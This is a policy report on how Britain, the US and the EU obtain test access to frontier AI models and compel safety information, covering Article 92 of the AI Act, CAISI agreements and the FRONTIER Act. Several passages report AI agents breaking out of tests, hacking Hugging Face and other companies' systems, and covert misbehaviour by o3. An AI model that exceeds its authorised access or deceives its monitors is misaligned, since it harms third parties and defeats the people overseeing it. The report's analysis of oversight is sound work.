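Export controls were not on their list. When the Commerce Department used them five weeks later, it could restrict who received a model but did not gain a general right to test one, so the argument about testing still holds. It matters less in practice, because a government that can block a model's release has a strong means of persuading its developer to agree to formally voluntary testing.

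Ball and Frazier proposed a testing period of two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber risk, it would tell CISA, whose director could draw on a federal response fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree, because no company wants to be blamed for cyberattacks after skipping a federal test, and because cooperation would make a mandatory system less likely.

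The proposal has two weaknesses. First, two or three weeks is only 10 to 15 working days, fewer than the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. Second, the CISA director can use the fund only if a "specific significant incident" is likely to happen imminently. Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify. But a test shows what a model can do in general, so officials might struggle to say which specific incident the model would cause.

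### The case for a power to compel

MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator. The regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harms. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but argued that, because AISI relied on companies' cooperation and was distant from any regulator, there was a gap between finding a risk and preventing it.

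Narayan's own evidence supports the second half of that criticism. He agreed when Maynard put it to him that Britain could not stop the release of a dangerous model. He added that Britain could not stop powerful Chinese models either, and that it had to prepare for the risks as well as try to contain them.

Chinese models are a serious complication, but they are a weak reason to let access to American models depend on developers' goodwill. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can download and test them as deeply as it likes without permission. AISI reports on its website that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, delaying a dangerous closed model gives defenders at most a few months before similar capabilities spread.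 Those months would still help a hospital or power company that needed to repair its systems.

The proposal would also address a problem that better agreements cannot solve. Under a voluntary system, a developer has the most reason to refuse a test when it expects an embarrassing result or is in a hurry to release, which is also when an independent test is most useful. There is no public evidence that Anthropic skipped the test of Mythos 5.1 for either reason.

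A power to compel access would raise Britain's access score on paper from 2 to 3. The regulator's other two powers, to set conditions for release and to intervene, would affect Britain's sanctions score.

### British legislation

The UK government has promised an AI law but has not delivered one. In July 2025, when asked about mandatory testing, the minister Feryal Clark said the government would bring forward AI legislation, as its manifesto had promised, according to Parallel Parliament. In October, Narayan answered a similar question by describing AISI's voluntary work.

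The debate resumed in August 2026, after several developers disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests. Narayan said the government would consider requiring tests before release if existing mechanisms failed to provide adequate safeguards, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent him a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She also asked what duties companies had to report such incidents.

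Narayan had not defined what would count as a failure, but Anthropic's decision that month to bypass AISI with Mythos 5.1 seems a reasonable candidate. By December 2026, Parliament had still not passed a law on mandatory testing.

### Washington's permission

Even a binding British law would not secure AISI's access, because the US government can stop American companies from sharing their models abroad. As written, the 12 June directive also covered AISI's testers, and the US government did not lift the controls until 1 July, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then became available in Britain on 9 July, after a twelve-day wait for American clearance.

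The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used both episodes in its report *Science diplomacy*, published on 7 July 2026. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* quoted the committee's warning that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. Computer Weekly reported that the committee also criticised the government's idea of "sovereignty as leverage", in which a country doesn't need to own every part of a technology as long as it controls enough to bargain with.

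Narayan defended that idea the next day. He described how Britain was securing chips from Nvidia, finding other suppliers and building its own strengths in areas such as chip design. These measures may help in five years, but none would have made the Commerce Department lift its restrictions any sooner.

Oxford researchers told MPs the same week that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest, and could make servers on British soil unusable if they or their governments decided to restrict access. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes their proposals for Britain to take control of the computing that its critical services need and to develop advanced models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South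 Korea. AISI could test a joint model without American permission, but would still need access to the American models that people in Britain use.

As a more direct remedy, the Surrey paper proposed that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. It also warned the US that unexplained restrictions could push allies to build their own systems, as Europe did with the Galileo satellites when it feared losing GPS. That risk gives Washington some reason to agree. A guarantee could still fail in a crisis, but officials could at least cite a written promise if the White House objected to British testing, as it did in September.

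Such a guarantee would help if Washington told Anthropic not to provide a model, whereas a British testing law would help if Anthropic itself refused. If Britain had only the law, a company given contradictory orders by the two governments would probably obey its home government and keep the model out of Britain.

### Access scores

| Access, on paper / in use | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
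|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| US federal government | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| American states | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Britain scores 1 at the end of 2024 because its access depended on the companies' loose promise of "early or priority access" and on their willingness to provide each model. By the end of 2025 it had continuing collaborations with developers, which gave its testers much more access than a chat interface provides. The in-use score falls from 2 to 1 in 2026 because Anthropic skipped a test without ending its relationship with AISI, which suggests that developers still decide model by model. A reader who treats the Mythos 5.1 case as an isolated lapse could reasonably keep the score at 2.

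The US scores 2 on paper throughout because both CAISI's agreements and the June order are voluntary. Its in-use score rises to 3 in 2026 because a developer could no longer refuse a request without considering what the Commerce Department had done to Anthropic. Meta's delay is the best argument for leaving the in-use score at 2. A 4 would be too high because no public evidence shows that federal testers have used a legal right to examine a model's internals before release.

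The American states score 0 because neither California's law on frontier developers nor New York's gives officials a right to test a model. A state attorney general could seek evidence about a model in a lawsuit, but only after suspecting that its developer had broken the law.

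## What does the EU's legal right of access add?

Unlike Britain and the US, the EU has a legal right to test a frontier model without its developer's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act has given the European Commission this right since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. However, the right probably applies only once a model reaches the EU market, and by early December the Commission had not publicly used it.

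### How Article 92 works

The text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. An evaluation by the AI Office would go roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office establishes a ground for the evaluation. It may be checking whether a developer has met its obligations, or investigating systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models.
2. It consults the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. It does not need the Board's consent.
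3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's internal tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission gives the work to its own staff or appoints independent experts.
5. It sends the developer a request stating the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for failing to provide access.
6. The developer lets the testers in through an API (an interface for sending queries to a model from other software) or by other technical means, including source code.

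The word "request" is misleading, because the developer has a legal duty to comply.

In an emergency, officials would do better to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk than to check compliance, because they could start sooner. They can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information they obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so they first have to request documents, wait for them and find them lacking. An investigation of systemic risk doesn't have this condition. It would typically follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, but the AI Office can also start one itself. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

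The structured dialogue is optional. It could help testers decide where to look, since a company's engineers know which results worried them. But Article 92 sets no time limit for it, so a developer could prolong it to delay a test. The Commission also holds less formal "technical compliance dialogues", which began in 2025. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls these its "first tool of choice" and reserves its enforcement powers for cases where they are not sufficient.

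### What testers can demand

Article 92 doesn't mention a model's weights, so a developer could have argued that they were off limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which puts the article into practice, settles the point. It entered into force on 10 August, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes.

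The regulation lists access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, as well as access to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and for more if the evaluation requires it. This is enough for white-box testing, and it includes the weights, which Britain failed to get in 2023.

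A company could also comply in form and still spoil a test, and several provisions deal with this:

- The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a developer can't offer a connection that is too slow for thousands of queries.
- The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. A filter that blocks questions about hacking would probably count in a test of hacking ability.
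- The Commission can make the developer turn off logs of what the testers do. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission had proposed most of this in its consultation draft. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft included weights and employee-level access, and the final text kept both. One small change favours developers. The draft would have let the Commission require them to disable or remove logging measures, but the final text mentions only disabling.

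The most important limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A developer might accept queries through an API but argue that officials did not need its weights to find out whether a model could break into a network. The Commission would have a good answer in Apollo Research's experiment with o3, in which editing the model's reasoning nearly doubled its rate of covert misbehaviour. But no court has ruled on how much access the Commission can demand.

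Before appointing an independent expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do, such as those at METR and Apollo Research, learned by working with the companies. A strict reading of the rules would exclude the most experienced testers, but a loose one would let a company's recent contractor evaluate that company's model.

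The regulation requires the Commission to consider these ties, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission can choose experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, or directly from the Scientific Panel, whose members mostly work in academia. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

### Does the right apply before release?

The text of the Act only weakly supports the statement in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. On the most natural reading, a developer can finish a new model,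 test it for months and prepare its launch before Article 92 applies.

Two arguments support a wider reading. First, a developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced, so at least one duty begins before release. Second, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It would be strange if officials could stop a launch without the power to examine the model. However, they could base such an order on documents alone, and a model can be "made available" again after its first release, so the provision may mainly concern models already on the market.

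Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market only if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. If a developer used an unreleased model to screen its European customers for fraud, the model would probably qualify. If the developer used the same model in California to help design the next one, the link to the EU market would be much weaker.

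*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, along with objections to them. One reading relies on the Act's coverage of AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. It would cover a developer whose staff in Dublin used an unreleased system, but might not cover one whose users were all in San Francisco. On Pistillo's account, the research exemption in Article 2(8) applies only before any deployment, so a company could not keep calling a system "research" while its staff relied on it for everyday work.

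Incidents in summer 2026 gave this question practical importance. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes the company's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The Commission could evaluate the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell in Europe, but it may have no right to evaluate the internal model that OpenAI identified in the Hugging Face break-in.

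That is a serious gap for catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A model can do harm before anyone sells it if it escapes human control or a spy steals its weights. Testing after release is more useful against misuse by customers, because the developer of a closed model can still tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer has published the weights, neither step affects copies already downloaded.

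Testing a model after its release can still reveal something about the next one. If officials found that a model on sale hid its intentions during tests, they could ask whether its successor did the same. But developers now release new versions every few months, and a new version may have abilities the old one lacked.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos

In spring 2026 the Commission still relied on developers' goodwill for access. On 11 May its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed OpenAI's intention to provide GPT-5.5 and said it would be "ideal" to get Mythos too, which Anthropic had not agreed to provide, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Regnier could not yet say whether OpenAI's model would go to the AI Office, the Commission's digital department or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

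Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by June. Britain's AISI had been testing the model in April. Why did Britain get access first, when it also lacked a legal right to it?

Skill is part of the answer. AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024, so its evaluation would support the company's account of Mythos more convincingly than one from an office that had never published a comparable test.

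RUSI found that developers are wary of regulators, and this probably mattered as well. ENISA can't fine a company under the AI Act, so Anthropic took less risk by offering Mythos to ENISA than it would have by offering it to the AI Office. But ENISA was also the natural choice for a model whose main danger was hacking. Wariness can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was willing to deal with the same Commission, and Germany's cybersecurity agency had no direct access to Mythos even though it doesn't enforce the Act's rules for these models.

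Security may have mattered more. Mythos could attack corporate networks, so a developer would want to know exactly who would use it and on which computers. AISI could answer those questions from experience. After OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5, the Commission was still deciding which body would receive the model.

Home-state politics is the least convincing explanation for the delay in spring. Britain is a close American security partner, which may have reassured Anthropic. But the American interventions on the public record (the June 12 directive and the White House's objection in September) came later and affected Britain too.

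We have only a few months of evidence from two companies, so we can't separate these causes cleanly. AISI's record and its ability to handle a dangerous model seem the most likely explanations, and the EU could develop both without changing its law. Article 92 might not have helped even if it had been in force earlier, because Anthropic was keeping Mythos off the European market.

### Since August 2026

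The AI Office started with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some developers received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

The language became tougher in September. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could evaluate models and even recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Officials' right to test a model may depend on whether it is available there.

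The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks followed in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, states that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. If the formal replies are also insufficient, that will meet the condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92. The other route to an evaluation is an alert from the Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

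*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had, by 6 December, "only sent requests for information" in the two cases and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory could support a fine without establishing any right to test the research model.

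There is no public evidence that the Commission has used Article 92 against any developer. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September, but Anthropic had offered Mythos before the right existed, and neither company is known to have cooperated after a formal request. The Commission need not open proceedings before evaluating a model, so an evaluation could in principle be under way without an announcement.

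### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in late July. The difference may be due to who counts as a member.

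Forty specialists could run a few good evaluations, but they also have to read developers' reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit. Outside experts can help, but they can't replace a permanent team that has practised on earlier models. The Scientific Panel advises on evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

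### Can an unused power change behaviour?

According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU insists that its law is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines or bans. A developer that expects officials to examine its model has reason to test more carefully, keep better records and answer informal questions, so the Commission may never need to use its power to demand access. On this view, the dialogues that have run since 2025 already benefit from Article 92, because a company that refuses to cooperate knows the Commission could later compel access. Virkkunen made the link openly in her June answer, saying access would become mandatory in August "where necessary". Anthropic's offer to ENISA came only about two months before that deadline.

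Christoph supports part of this argument with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for large platforms in 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. It fined nobody in the first year, but Christoph argues that companies took the law more seriously once they saw officials requesting information and publishing preliminary findings.

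In that precedent, the Commission had visibly begun to use its powers. The precedent suggests that regulators can influence companies without fining them, but it is weak evidence that a power works when nobody has seen it used. Christoph similarly argues that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

The sceptics also have some evidence from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic knew that from August the Commission could compel answers, yet the AI Office found their voluntary documents inadequate and had to make formal requests. The AI Office's small staff weakens the threat further, since a developer can guess how many models it could examine in a year. Even a fully staffed office would learn things from a first evaluation that it can't learn by waiting, such as how long a company takes to set up deep access and which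 parts of a request its lawyers contest.

The EU's unused right of access has probably made informal talks with developers more productive, but there is no sign that it has let officials examine any model more deeply. Using it for one well-chosen evaluation would do more for its credibility than further reminders that it exists. The best candidate would be a model already on sale in Europe, because the developer could not refuse by citing the research exemption.

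### The EU's access score

| Access, on paper / in use | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 |

The Act was already in force at the end of 2024, but the EU scores 0 on paper at both earlier dates because officials could not yet use Article 92 and had no known testing agreement in its place. A reader who credits powers that developers could anticipate might prefer a 1 for 2025.

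The implementing regulation allows access deep enough for a 4, but the on-paper score for December 2026 is 3 because the right is unused and probably applies only after release. The in-use score is 1 because, as far as outsiders can tell, ENISA's access to models depends on the developers' consent. Britain has the same in-use score, although AISI has tested far more models.

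## What can governments compel developers to tell them?

The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act by asking companies questions, although it could also have demanded to test their models. A government can use questions to learn things that testing cannot reveal, such as who can copy a model's weights or how staff use a model that the company has never released. How much it learns depends on whether it can choose the questions and check the answers.

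Suppose officials worry that someone could steal a model. A fixed report (level 2 on the scale for compelled information) would describe the developer's security measures. A power to ask questions (level 3) would let officials demand to know who allowed a contractor to copy some files. A power to verify the answer (part of level 4) would let them read the access logs themselves and interview the contractor.

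### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose a reporting duty on developers. The Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied it to companies that were building a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to build one. The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report on:

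- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and total computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The cluster reports could therefore show officials who could train a reportable model within about a month, even if the company had announced nothing.

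The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, under which the president can demand information from industry, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. In September it proposed replacing this one-off survey with regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would tell the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any requests for clarification.

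For example, a company planning to start training on 1 September would have had to give notice by 15 April. If officials had sent questions on 1 May, they would have had the answers by the end of May, three months before training began. Because the duty began when a company planned to train a model, it would have covered a model that the company never released. The required topics were a minimum, so officials could also have asked about other matters, such as a model's use inside the company.

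The burden would have been small. Commerce expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The rule's weakness was its legal basis. Commerce had to justify asking about safety by arguing that the armed forces and their suppliers needed reliable models, and that the country had to prepare for enemies misusing them. Those arguments are reasonable, but an executive order is easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never finalised the rule, so developers never had to submit the quarterly notices.

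No federal law has since specifically required developers to report safety tests or AI incidents. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors, but a dangerous test result is not necessarily one. Developers also share information under their voluntary agreements with CAISI. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a president could order another survey as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act's temporary powers.

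### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California and New York have filled part of this gap. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it close to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. It borrows heavily from the state laws, which it would largely override. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

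| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Federal bill: FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size for the fuller duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
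| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Similar to California | Every three months, or on another schedule that Commerce accepts |
| Follow-up questions | No express power for the office that receives reports | Possibly, through new rules | Commerce could order a fresh assessment of the largest developers |
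| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, from about six months after enactment |

The deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened. If a Californian developer discovered on 1 March that a model had deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, the developer would have until 16 March to tell the state. Under New York's rule, the deadline would be 4 March. A company with poor monitoring might never discover the incident, so a short deadline is of little use unless companies must also look for incidents.

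The definition of an incident matters even more. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a model's deception of its developer's monitors can be reportable without such harm. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, drops the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control. If an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might therefore have to report it under the federal bill but not under SB 53. This is a serious defect in SB 53, because officials most need to hear about a theft or a loss of control before anyone gets hurt.

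California's SB 53 and New York's law both directly cover models used inside a company, which few other rules do. But SB 53 requires developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, and developers write both documents themselves. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries but has no express power to request the full assessments. The state's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but would first need to suspect a breach, and a bland summary gives little reason for suspicion. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to request more, because it can write rules for the developers it oversees.

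The FRONTIER Act's most important addition is verification. It would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department, which would work as follows:

1. The verifier asks for whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted records, systems and interviews with staff. This covers models that the company uses only internally.
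2. At least every six months, it sends a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the company can't edit the findings first. The report must mention any limits on the verifier's access.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether the plan is adequate.
4. Commerce can demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, or order another assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

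Officials would therefore get their follow-up questions answered mainly through the verifier, which would spare Commerce from recruiting hundreds of specialists. But because the developer would choose and pay the verifier, the verifier would have a reason to please it. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

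Developers below that size would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. The bill is inconsistent about how much of the audit officials would see. One clause gives Commerce a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send the department unredacted versions of anything they redact for publication. Congress would need to settle this, because a developer could otherwise hide the most important parts from officials.

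LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to House committees. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. Even if it were enacted, the first verification reports would take more than a year, because Commerce would have to write the rules and license a verifier before the largest developers' deadline began to run.

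### Article 91 and the requests of August 2026

The EU requires some fixed reports, but its main advantage is the power to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. It can also make requests on behalf of the Scientific Panel if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

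Unlike the Defense Production Act, the article gives officials no right to search an office or take sworn testimony. They can check some answers by testing the model under Article 92. If a company claimed that its model refused to help with cyberattacks, testers could try to make it help. Checking a claim that only 20 employees could copy the weights would be much harder.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Accounts differ on who received which questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets, one on security for some developers of the most advanced models and one on copyright for more than 30 companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions on safety,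 security and training. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the EU, says that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The likeliest explanation is that the safety questions went to a smaller group than the 30-plus companies reported.

According to Euractiv, the security questions covered:

- how developers protect their models and data centres, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
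- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

These are sensible questions for an office with few testers. Answers about evaluators' access, for example, could show the Commission what developers already give bodies such as AISI and METR. A company would then find it harder to argue that similar access was impractical.

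The copyright questions concerned how companies comply with European copyright law, including their duty to publish a summary of their training data. Virkkunen said the questions went to developers that had not published the summary or had ignored informal enquiries. This suggests that the fixed duty worked poorly in its first year, when the Commission could not yet enforce it. Some developers may also not yet have had to publish a summary, because companies generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

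The Commission has not named the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were recipients.

Mätzler gives the document's title as "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company that receives a simple request can be fined for a misleading answer but not for staying silent, and the Commission must take a formal decision to compel a reply. The AI Act seems to work similarly in practice. Euractiv reported that a company would receive a second request before it risked a fine for not answering. This gives an uncooperative developer extra time, which could matter if officials were asking about a fast-moving danger.

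The answers to the August requests are not public, nor are OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the later questions about the summer's hacks. In the case of the hacks, the formal power at least gave officials a way to press for more than the companies had volunteered. Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers the hacks at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

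The AI Office has other ways to learn what a company leaves out. Mätzler notes that it has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for businesses that build products on a developer's model. An employee who knows that a documented security measure was never put in place could tell officials what to ask next. Such tips are much more useful to a regulator that can ask its own questions than to one that must wait for the next scheduled report.

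### Britain's general powers

Britain has no law that lets officials demand safety information from a company on the grounds that it develops frontier AI. It also has no dedicated requirement to report incidents involving AI agents.

Several British authorities have information powers that could help in a particular case:

- The Information Commissioner can require a company to explain how it uses personal data, and can inspect its systems.
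- Ofcom, the communications regulator, can question online services covered by the Online Safety Act, which include some chatbots.
- Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can demand information to help them review a takeover or investment, and AI is one of the sectors covered.

If an AI agent broke into a British hospital's records, the Information Commissioner could ask the developer how it had handled patients' data, but could not use that power to find out whether the company's next model could design a pathogen. The investment law deals more directly with national security, but it applies only when somebody buys a stake or an asset. A parliamentary committee can ask a company about anything, but it has no practical way to punish a witness for refusing to answer.

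AISI therefore relies on what developers choose to tell it. A developer can share detailed technical information about a model it is proud of without disclosing a failure that AISI doesn't know about.

### Internal models and unchecked answers

Models that companies use only internally are the largest gap in these arrangements. A developer may use a new model for months to write code or design its successor before releasing it, and until then officials have no product to test. Biden's order applied early enough to cover this period, starting from the planning of a training run. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but requires only a summary. The EU's research exemption may shield an unreleased model from questions as well as tests.

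Revenue thresholds create another gap. Suppose a company raises $20 billion, trains a very powerful model and uses it only for its own research. With no products, it might have almost no revenue, so it would not have to send California summaries of its internal risks. The FRONTIER Act would exempt it from the same duty, because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. Both laws would still require it to report serious incidents. But few outsiders could notice that something had gone wrong at a company with no customers, so officials need its regular reports more.

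Even an honest company can give a government wrong answers. A security team may sincerely report that all copies of a model are on protected servers because it doesn't know about a copy on a researcher's machine. A fine for false statements would not help, since the team believes what it wrote. Someone has to inspect the company's computers. By December 2026, no government had publicly used a legal power to do so at a frontier developer.

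Agents make occasional reporting even less useful. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's law assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent can change its plans over a long series of actions. They also point out that several companies may share responsibility for one agent. The model's developer may not know which tools a customer has connected to it, and the customer may not know what the developer found in testing, so a truthful report from either company could miss a danger that arises from combining the model with those tools.

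This is a good reason to ask both companies and to let officials see records of what an agent did. But officials would struggle to read millions of records, and many would contain customers' private data. A reasonable compromise would be for officials to receive regular reports and have the right to see the underlying records after an incident.

### Should duties attach to the company or the model?

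Laws that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation are called model-based. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposed that duties depend on the developer instead, for example on its annual spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change quickly.

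Their main objection is that training thresholds miss dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to think about a question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks, yet it almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold on training does not count the computing power a model uses to think after training.

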